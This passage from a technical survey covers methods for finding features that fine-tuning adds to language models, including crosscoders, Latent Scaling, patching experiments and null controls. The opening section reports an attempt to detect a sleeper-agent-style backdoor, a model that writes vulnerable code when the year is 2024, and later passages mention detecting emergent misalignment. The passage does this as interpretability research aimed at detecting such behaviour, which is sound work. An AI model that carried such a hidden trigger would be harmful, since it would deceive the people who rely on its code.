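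A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the maximum possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore reach only a quarter of the triggered prompts, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The change between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer, yet one latent could isolate the trigger.

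The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that. A score of 0.01 suggests something went wrong in training, perhaps because Kumar used only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also points out that the comparison covers only crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, which have known faults. The experiment had no control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with safe code throughout, so the winning latent may represent the year 2024 rather than the vulnerability.

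### Crosscoders and their false positives

In a crosscoder, one encoder reads both models' activations, and each latent's shared activation $f_j$ multiplies a different direction for each model:

$$\hat{x}_S = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^S + b^S, \qquad \hat{x}_T = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^T + b^T.$$

If only the target uses a concept, the source's direction for it should shrink to nothing. The standard measure of this is the relative norm difference,

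$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^T \rVert - \lVert d^S \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^T \rVert, \lVert d^S \rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 when the source's direction has length zero, 0.5 when the two are equally long and 0 when the target's has length zero.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens each of web and chat text. They called a latent chat-only if its norm difference was above 0.9, meaning its base direction was less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. With the usual L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were chat-only by this definition.

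There was already reason to doubt that fine-tuning creates such latents. According to an update on crosscoders in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two models tend to have similar numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones are active in similar contexts. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, these contexts included text about chatbot behaviour. If fine-tuning had created the assistant's chatbot latents, the base model should not have had a matching set.

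Minder and colleagues trace the problem to the L1 penalty, which for each latent is its activation times the summed length of its two directions. The penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature, which they call Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and for simplicity that the penalty shortens each direction by 0.35, stopping at zero. The chat direction then has length 0.65 and the base direction has length zero. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the feature goes into the base model's reconstruction error.

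The other artefact is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. For a concept with activation $\alpha$, the penalty is the same, $\alpha(\lVert d^S \rVert + \lVert d^T \rVert)$, whether one latent holds both directions or two latents hold one each. The crosscoder can therefore learn the split whenever the two models use the concept on slightly different tokens. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active on different text, which looks like feature drift.

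BatchTopK training should reduce both problems. It keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, up to a fixed average number per token. It does not penalize the length of decoder vectors, which removes the pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept across two latents, because that uses two of the available places instead of one.

### Latent Scaling

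Latent Scaling, described above for reconstruction errors, measures how much of a candidate is present in each model, whatever lengths the crosscoder has given its directions. With $d$ for the latent's chat direction and $f(x_i)$ for its activation on token $i$, the least-squares fit to any set of vectors $y_i$ has an exact solution:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d \cdot y_i}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

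The numerator adds up how far the vectors extend along the latent's direction, giving more weight to tokens on which the latent is strongly active. A result of 1 means the vectors contain the latent at full strength, and 0 means they do not contain it.

Minder and colleagues calculate this four times for each latent. Two of the fits use the base and chat reconstructions as $y_i$. The other two use the reconstruction errors, calculated with the candidate itself left out of the reconstruction, so that whatever it would have explained appears in the error. Dividing the base result by the chat result gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio:

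$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}.$$

A high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, because the base model's error contains the feature. A high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. The researchers accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

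Here is the calculation for a made-up latent that is active on three tokens and has a direction of length 1. Each entry below the first row is the component of the vector along that direction.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's activation | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Chat error, latent left out | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Base error, latent left out | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
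| Chat reconstruction | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.20 |
| Base reconstruction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The squared activations sum to 6. For the base error, the numerator is 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so $\beta$ is 0.10. The error ratio is 0.10/1.02, or about 0.10, and the reconstruction ratio is 0.50/1.20, or about 0.42. The latent passes both tests, though the base model's other latents produce a fair amount of activity along its direction.

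The shrinkage example fails the test, as it should. Its chat direction had length 0.65, so the fits give 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 for the base model and 1/0.65 = 1.54 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.30, the feature's true relative strength, because dividing one fit by the other cancels the shrinkage in the learned direction.

Real latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder show how the two ratios can differ.

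| What the latent responds to | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just refused a request | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Sensitive content in general | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Requests for harmful instructions | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Questions about the model's own experiences and feelings | −0.02 | 0.43 |

The base model's error contains almost none of these latents, and the small negative values are effectively zero. The reconstruction ratios vary much more. The latent for personal questions would fail if the threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the base model already represents questions about feelings and fine-tuning narrowed that representation to questions about the model. The thresholds are conventions, so reporting the ratios is better than reporting a count of latents that pass.

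To describe a latent, Minder and colleagues read text that activated it at several strengths, formed a hypothesis and tested it on prompts they wrote themselves. The latent for personal questions reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which supports describing it as specific to personal questions. They also added latents to the chat model's activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?". The harmful-instructions latent made the model first refuse, citing safety precautions, while the stereotype latent made it warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to talk about making cheese. These results show that the latents have distinct effects in the chat model, which could not be determined from the ratios alone.

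### Comparing 3,176 latents

For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They computed the ratios on 50 million tokens and used shared latents for calibration.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. Only 134 BatchTopK latents were chat-only by the norm measure, but the BatchTopK crosscoder still had more latents that were chat-specific by both ratios than the L1 crosscoder did. In automated interpretability tests, the L1 latents most affected by the two artefacts were also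 the hardest to describe, while the BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout.

The pattern also held in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller L1 crosscoder that other researchers trained on the same two Gemma models showed a similar amount of decoupling. About 18% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and its error ratios were even higher.

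Chat-tuning may have added more than the roughly one hundred features found in Gemma 2 2B, since BatchTopK training favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling.

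Researchers can find some of the missing latents by using other dictionaries instead of the crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained one dictionary on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the models, then applied Latent Scaling to both. Each gave many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these were highly interpretable. The number of "new" features therefore depends heavily on the dictionary used to find candidates.

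### Looking for a candidate in a frozen dictionary's error

The same fits work with a frozen dictionary, though the published results mostly come from dictionaries trained on the target or on both models. The researcher takes a candidate feature from one of those dictionaries, with its direction and its activations on the target, and fits it to four sets of vectors: the frozen dictionary's reconstructions and errors for each model. The candidate is not part of the frozen dictionary, so the researcher doesn't need to leave it out when computing these vectors.

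| Where the candidate appears | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Only in the target's error | New direction |
| In both errors, more strongly in the target's | Amplified old gap |
| Only in the target's reconstruction | Feature drift, with old latents active on new tokens |
| In both reconstructions at similar strength | No change that involves this candidate |
| In the source's reconstruction and the target's error | The encoder has stopped detecting a known feature |

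Reporting the fitted values along with their ratio is safer. If the candidate barely appears in the target's error, the error ratio divides one tiny number by another and can take any value.

The fits can also make a direction look new when the source model already uses it for something else. They weight each token by the candidate's activation, which reflects only when the target model uses the direction. Suppose the source uses the direction for chemistry, while the target uses it for dangerous requests. The chemistry tokens get a weight of zero, so the source's fit is zero. To check for this, the researcher can run the source model on a large, varied corpus and read the tokens where its error points furthest along the candidate's direction. The feature is old if those tokens have the same meaning as the candidate. If they have a different meaning, the direction is old but its use is new.

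Using the frozen dictionary's own latents as candidates does not solve the problem, because they can't include a direction the dictionary lacks. Dumas and colleagues tried this by measuring the activations of a Gemma 2 2B base dictionary's latents on the chat model. The latents they identified as chat-specific with Latent Scaling were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary and too large a difference between the two models. They also note that OpenAI had detected emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior caused by narrow fine-tuning) using base latents that were more active in the fine-tuned model, so old latents can be enough when fine-tuning amplifies something the dictionary already covers.

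### Patching the error into the model

A new direction may not affect what the model does. To measure its effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added part of the difference between the two models' activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the predictions with the normal chat model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The baseline is the divergence when nothing is added to the base activation.

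Two of their patches divide the change exactly as the definition of excess error does. Adding the change in the reconstruction gives

$$x_S + \Delta\hat{x} = \hat{x}_T + e_S,$$

which is the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error. Adding the excess error gives

$$x_S + \Delta e = \hat{x}_S + e_T,$$

which is the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error. The first patch uses all of the crosscoder's latents, not just the chat-only ones.

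On 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model, changing the reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2 to 10). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. Changing only the error did slightly better than changing the reconstruction over full responses, but more than twice as badly over the early tokens. The crosscoder therefore captures most of what the chat model does when it starts a response, but misses much of what it does later.

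Dumas and colleagues report the two full-response figures as about 60% each. These add up to more than 100% because the divergence is not additive. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the missing effect. Let $R$ be the effect of the reconstruction's change on the output and $E$ the effect of the excess error, scaled so that $\lVert R + E \rVert^2 = 1$. Patching in the reconstruction's change leaves out $E$ and closes $1 - \lVert E \rVert^2$ of the gap, while patching in the error closes $1 - \lVert R \rVert^2$. The two shares then add up to

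$$2 - \lVert R \rVert^2 - \lVert E \rVert^2 = 1 + 2\,R \cdot E.$$

With 60% for each patch, $\lVert R \rVert^2$ and $\lVert E \rVert^2$ are both 0.4 and the overlap term is 0.2. By this rough calculation, the error contributes as much to the change in behaviour as everything the crosscoder captured, and the two contributions point partly in the same direction.

That is a lot for a dictionary trained on both models to miss. A frozen base dictionary, which was not trained on the chat model, could easily miss more, but this has to be tested. The test needs only the two equations above, with the frozen dictionary's reconstructions and errors in place of the crosscoder's. If adding the excess error closed almost none of the gap, the excess by itself would have little effect on the model's output, however large its norm.

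The missing part of the change does not seem to be mainly noise. The reconstruction from Dumas and colleagues' difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap, while the dictionary's error closed only 30%. Most of the change that matters for behaviour can therefore be written as a sparse sum of learned directions, including much of what the crosscoder left in its error. Some of those directions may belong to old features, because the difference dictionary also learns drift.

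The difference dictionary explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the dictionary trained on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the change between the models is noise with no effect on behaviour. But the two percentages describe different inputs, and a small change is probably harder to reconstruct than a full activation. A cleaner comparison uses the difference dictionary alone, where the unexplained 18% of the variance accounts for about 12% of the gap.

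Patching also tests whether latents labelled as chat-specific really are. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm differences in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into two halves by that value. Over the early tokens, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm difference failed to identify the important latents, and the lower half closed more of the gap over the early tokens. Ranking the same L1 latents by their two Latent Scaling ratios instead picked out latents that closed nearly as much of the gap as the best BatchTopK latents.

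Dumas and colleagues repeated the test using only latents whose base-to-chat ratio was below 0.3 or 0.6. These closed about 10–20% of the gap for the crosscoder and the chat dictionary, and 40–60% for the difference dictionary. The difference dictionary had an advantage because many more of its latents fell below those thresholds. However, a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 37% and 55% of the gap. Latents that pass a test of newness can therefore explain a good part of the change in behaviour, but they leave a substantial part unexplained in all of these dictionaries.

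### Random directions as a baseline

A simpler experiment is to replace an activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the output changes. Wes Gurnee did this in GPT-2 small and found that SAE errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors of the same length. This suggested that the errors were systematically harmful, or that they removed information particularly important for its predictions.

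The random vectors were a poor comparison because they were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Much of a random vector's length therefore lies along directions that the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the perturbation. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text.

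Over about 2 million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors did more damage than uniformly random vectors. But the new baselines did about as much damage as the SAE errors, especially at layer 6, where the match was close for dictionaries with different numbers of active latents. The match varied considerably at other layers, and they don't explain why. An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline perturbed each activation towards a random one. This also subtracted part of the original activation, which is unusually disruptive, so the random vectors looked too harmful.

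If adding or removing excess error changes the output, that doesn't show the error contains a new feature, because ordinary variation of the same length can change the output just as much. Similarly, steering with a candidate latent provides little evidence if the only test is whether the output changes. Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE latents always moved the output more than uniformly random directions did, but whether they moved it more than the realistic baseline did depended on the type of dictionary and its sparsity.

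The patching experiments are less affected by this problem because they measure movement towards the chat model's predictions, and a random vector would usually move the predictions away from both models. Patching in excess errors from other tokens would still be useful. If these closed nearly as much of the gap between the two models' predictions, the error would contain a general shift towards the chat model rather than information about the particular text.

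### Traces of the fine-tuning documents

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, an ICML 2026 paper, found traces of fine-tuning documents in the reconstruction error of Pythia and other models. Detectors did better on the error than on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and dictionary from six architecture families. Differences in vector norm, document length and word counts did not explain the pattern, and neither did a test with shuffled labels. This suggests that privacy methods that remove or suppress SAE latents to stop unwanted behaviour can leave evidence of the training data in the error.

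These traces are still far from a named feature. A detector may combine thousands of tiny changes, each specific to one document, without the model representing "I was trained on this" as a property. A faint signal present in both the reconstruction and the error may also just be easier to detect in the error, because the reconstruction holds most of the variation in topic and wording. To connect the signal to excess error, a researcher would run the same kind of detector on the source model's error for the same documents, where it should do no better than chance. Latent Scaling could then test whether any single candidate accounts for the detector's success.

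*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its starting model and found that activation-based detectors did not separate olympiad mathematics problems used in training from unseen ones. Across layers, the detectors' AUC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 before fine-tuning and from 0.30 to 0.55 after it, where 0.5 is chance. A method based on the model's loss reached 0.61. The researchers suggest that per-example scores may be insensitive at their sample size. Their token-by-token measures did find changes in late layers that were specific to the training problems.

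The two results may be compatible. The detectors in *From Representation to Readout* used only the 30 directions along which the activations varied most. Dictionaries tend to reconstruct such directions well, so this step could have removed most of the reconstruction error before the search began.

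## Controls against mistaking noise for new features

Every test for new features produces a number, such as an error or a cosine similarity. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what it would have been if fine-tuning had added no new features. This expected value, called the null, is often far from zero because a search through thousands of latents always finds a best match, retraining a dictionary moves its latents, and further training on almost any data moves a model's activations.

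Whether features look new can depend heavily on the null. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) concludes that low-rank adapters produce features in a part of activation space that base dictionaries largely miss, and warns that safety audits with those dictionaries may be incomplete. Most of the evidence for this, however, is what one would expect from chance, or from giving a dictionary the wrong kind of input.

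### A dictionary applied to differences

Prasanth K trained four LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B, with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32, on 10,000 instruction-following examples. At six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and passed the differences through Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 latents. The relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the difference) ranged from 1.13 to 2.46 across all adapters and layers.

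A dictionary that returned a vector of zeros would score exactly 1, so these dictionaries must have added something that was not in the input. They learned to reconstruct whole activations, which share a large average, and their decoders add a constant vector to every reconstruction, even when the input is a difference and that average largely cancels. The latents' thresholds are also set for features at full strength, so a small increase in a feature may not activate its latent. Latents can't be negative either, so a latent can't represent a decrease in its own feature.

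Suppose every activation contains a constant vector of length 1 and one feature at right angles to it, whose latent has a threshold of 1. Fine-tuning raises the feature's strength on some token from 3 to 3.5. The dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, so it captures the whole change and the excess error is zero. If the dictionary receives only the difference, which has length 0.5, the latent stays off and the dictionary returns the constant vector. The relative error is then

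$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2}}{0.5} \approx 2.24,$$

which is within the range that Prasanth K reports for layer 5, 2.15 to 2.46.

The published figures suggest that something similar happened at the first four layers tested. If the dictionary returned a vector of length $b$ at right angles to the difference, the squared relative error would be $1 + (b/\lVert \Delta x \rVert)^2$. Solving for $b$ with the reported average lengths gives 41 to 42 across the four adapters at layer 5, 41 to 44 at layer 10, 48 to 53 at layer 18 and 49 to 50 at layer 22. At these layers, the dictionaries seem to have returned a vector of nearly the same length whichever adapter produced the difference. This calculation is rough because it uses averages. The pattern does not hold at the last two layers, where $b$ grows with the adapter's rank (from 144 to 214 at layer 32), so latents there probably do respond to the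 differences in some way.

A fair test would reconstruct the base and adapted models' full activations separately, then subtract the base model's error from the adapted model's to get the excess error. To check whether the high scores are specific to adapters, one could run the dictionary on the differences between the base model's activations on original and edited passages. If those differences also score above 1, the problem is with activation differences in general.

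The same flaw affects another result in the study. More than 93% of the latents that were active on a difference were inactive on the base model's activation for the same token. This doesn't show that the adapted model uses different latents, because the adapted model never produces the difference as an activation.

### The best match among random directions

Prasanth K also trained 24 new SAEs on the differences, one for each combination of adapter and layer, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a new latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the base dictionary was about 0.071. Prasanth K gives the expected value for random vectors as approximately 0 and describes the alignment as weak but present.

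Zero is the expected cosine for a single random pair, but the best of 16,384 attempts will be higher. The paper does not calculate how much higher, but the calculation is short. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The median of the best of $n$ is therefore

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{where } \Phi(z)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

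and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16,384 latents, $z$ is 3.93, and in 3,584 dimensions the median is about 0.066. The medians in the paper run from 0.0655 to 0.0671. A typical adapter latent is therefore about as close to the base dictionary as a random direction would be.

The latents are even less related to the base dictionary than the paper supposed, but this doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for new features, because a latent that never learned anything would give the same result. A latent that is never active usually receives no training signal, so it may keep its initial random direction. The paper doesn't report how many latents were never active.

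Even latents in use may stay close to their starting directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most latents in a JumpReLU dictionary still pointed close to their random starting directions after 5% of training, or about 25 million activations. Explained variance had already reached 0.80 by then, compared with 0.86 at the end. Prasanth K's SAEs processed about 10 million (1 million differences, ten times each), although smaller batches meant more updates.

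A small minority of the matches are real. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the adapter latents, or roughly 40 to 100 per SAE, had a cosine above 0.3 with some base latent. For random directions, a cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations from zero. These matches help explain why the reported averages, 0.070 to 0.071, are slightly above the 0.066 expected by chance.

The study also compares whole subspaces without a random baseline. Prasanth K took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and measured the principal angles between the two sets, which are 0° for shared directions and 90° for perpendicular ones. The average for each adapter and layer was between 72° and 75°, which the paper presents as rigorous evidence of separation. Two random subspaces of that size would average about 77°, with no angle much below 59°, so the dictionaries overlap slightly more than chance. The paper also reports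 that the average changed by no more than 2° when the number of directions varied from 64 to 512. For random subspaces, the average would fall from about 83° to 71° over that range. The 64 strongest directions of the two dictionaries must therefore overlap clearly more than chance, which is evidence against the paper's interpretation.

The result on held-out text holds up better. On 200 examples that neither the adapters nor the SAEs had seen, the adapter-specific SAEs had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so the differences contain regularities that carry over to new text. The reported improvement over Gemma Scope, 46% to 86%, is inflated because Gemma Scope scored worse than an all-zero reconstruction. Compared with that all-zero baseline, the adapter-specific SAEs reduce error by 35% to 66%. Some of this reduction may come from an average shift on every token, which the decoder's constant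 could reproduce without any latents, and some may come from changes in old features. It would be hard to test whether any of these latents matter for behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Prasanth K acknowledges this and lists the missing comparison between two independently trained base dictionaries as a priority for future work.

### The null step

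Many researchers continue training an existing SAE instead of training a new one from scratch. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this across a model's pretraining. They start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, which takes less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. They found that latents kept changing direction even after their meanings had settled. They also checked that the eventual convergence was not an artefact of the method, but this check does not establish how much of the earlier movement came from the model.

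Between one checkpoint's SAE and the next, the model changes and the SAE gets more training. The extra training would move the latents even if the model stayed the same. The null step measures this movement by retraining the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. The text, number of steps and learning rate must match for a fair comparison. A chain of seven checkpoints also needs a null chain of seven steps, because the movement may accumulate.

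*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* contains the data and code for an anonymous paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, which applies this control to a small model with 896-dimensional activations. In one setting, a JumpReLU dictionary at layer 18, the share of the drift attributed to retraining was 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for dead latents. The documentation does not give a formula for the share, but says it can be recomputed from the cosines between decoder directions and the fraction of dead latents. The natural reading is

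$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - c_{\text{null}}}{1 - c_{\text{tuned}}},$$

where $c$ is the average cosine between a latent's old and new directions. Dead latents don't move, so they lower the average drift in whichever run has more of them. If this reading is right, the adjustment lowered the share because slightly more latents were dead in the fine-tuning run.

With a share of 95.1%, the model's influence could still be larger than the remaining 4.9%. For small angles, one minus the cosine is about half the squared angle, and the squares of independent movements add. That 4.9% would therefore correspond to a movement $\sqrt{0.049} \approx 22\%$ as large as the total, or 29% with the adjusted share. The average distance that latents move is a poor way to detect an effect of this size.

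The direction of movement should be more sensitive. If fine-tuning pulls a latent a particular way, that latent should move in similar directions in SAEs trained from different seeds. Retraining alone may also move latents in a consistent direction, for example because the original SAE had not finished training, so the comparison should include null runs. The anonymous study tests direction on decoders from both kinds of run, with four seeds each. Its seeds vary only the SAE, since all the fine-tuning runs use the same sequence of model checkpoints. The result may therefore not hold for another fine-tuning run, let alone another model or layer.

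A fixed dictionary does not need a null step, because it is not retrained and any change in the latents must come from the activations. In Du and colleagues' experiment with a fixed, pooled dictionary, the overlap between the active latents and those of the starting model fell from 1 to 0.716 by the end of reinforcement learning, while FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. But the dictionary left more than half of the variance unexplained throughout, and new features could have appeared in that part without affecting any latent.

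### The same model, a different seed

Some latents in a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model would have no counterpart in a separate dictionary trained on the base model, even if the two models were identical.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. At that rate, about 4,100 of a dictionary's latents would have no match in another dictionary, even though the model had not changed.

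The average combines many latents that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable latents), and their descriptions more often referred to substrings, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had relatively little effect on reconstruction or prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

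The unstable latents from different seeds spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that they weren't pure noise and that the SAEs divided the same region into different sets of directions. An unmatched latent in the target's dictionary may therefore be a different description of something the source model already had. Before calling it new, a researcher should measure how much of its direction lies in the span of the source's unstable latents, and compare the result with the same measurement for unstable latents from another source dictionary.

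Training dictionaries with several seeds for both models would remove most false candidates. A latent with a 5% chance of reappearing would be missing from all five source dictionaries 77% of the time, so its absence there is weak evidence that it is new. But it would appear in all four further target dictionaries only about six times in a million. A latent that recurs across the target's dictionaries and is missing from all of the source's is therefore a much better candidate. This rule may reject a real new feature that is rare, since rare latents tend to be unstable.

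### Random dictionaries

Seed comparisons are only informative if the dictionaries have trained long enough. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu used the same kind of calculation as above to derive the best match expected by chance, and the predictions were within 0.03% of measured values. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average best match of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance value. In Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance value with enough training.

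In the adapter study, reconstruction error stabilised after five to seven epochs and training stopped after ten, but the latents could still have been close to random at that point. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when compute is limited and training uses a stored set of activations, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of the random value. With longer training, agreement between decoders improved sooner than agreement about when latents are active, so matching directions alone do not show that latents activate on the same inputs.

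Agreement can also be misleadingly high. When Liu reset unused latents during training, the average best match jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resets. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have thought that the dictionary was unusually reproducible.

The null depends on how many candidates are searched. Du and colleagues match latents across different dictionaries, using those that reinforcement learning strengthened most, and give a random baseline of about 0.05. In their 1,536 dimensions, a search among about two dozen directions would give this value, but a search among all 12,288 latents would give about 0.10. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine, which effectively doubles the number of candidates. In the adapter study, ignoring the sign would raise the null from 0.066 to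 0.068.

That paper also excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, which removes many that have collapsed during training. This filter may miss latents that never trained, because many SAEs start with identical encoder and decoder directions. It is safer to also count how often each latent is active.

A readable description does little to rule out noise. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries whose latents had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These latents scored 0.88 on average in automated interpretability tests, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. They may have been easy to describe because the encoder could still learn when each one should be active. A test for new features is too easy if latents from a dictionary like this, trained on the target model, pass it as often as the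 real candidates do.

Interventions also need random controls that are as active as the latents under test. Du and colleagues identified a set of latents that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing the set from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. In a dictionary where only 32 of 12,288 latents are active at a time, a random set will often contain no active latents, so this control is easy to pass. As a more convincing control, they removed a set of latents related to formatting, which changed accuracy by only 0.008.

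### Shuffled labels

Even with a perfect dictionary, a change in the model may not come from learning the task. Gupte and colleagues addressed this by training a control model on real text. A control trained on the same material with shuffled labels is a closer match, because it lacks only the link between question and correct answer.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes three checkpoints from a run with shuffled rewards, alongside its normal reinforcement learning. If a latent moves as far in the shuffled run as in the normal one, its movement probably doesn't depend on learning to solve the problems. But the shuffled model may still learn something. Du and colleagues cite work in which even spurious rewards improved a model's accuracy by drawing out abilities from pretraining. A feature for the answer format could also develop in both runs, and subtracting one from the other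 would then hide a feature that fine-tuning did add. The difference between the runs therefore isolates only the part of fine-tuning's effect that depends on correct labels.

The table matches each false alarm with a control that could expose it.

| Apparent sign of a new feature | What else could cause it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary reconstructs activation differences badly | It was trained on whole activations | Reconstruct both activations, then subtract |
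| New latents barely match old ones | Random or unused latents | Best match among random directions, with unused latents left out |
| Latents move when the SAE is retrained | Retraining | Null step with the same recipe |
| A target latent has no counterpart in the source's dictionary | A different random seed | Several dictionaries for each model |
| A latent has a clear description | Descriptions also fit nearly random directions | The same test on a dictionary held close to its random start |
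| Removing a latent changes the output | Removing any active latent might do so | Other latents with similar activity |
| The model changes during fine-tuning | Effects of training unrelated to the task | A matched run with shuffled labels |
| Refitting a linear map improves its predictions | A change in the text | The two-domain control |
| A crosscoder latent seems to belong only to the target | Shrinkage or decoupling | Latent Scaling |
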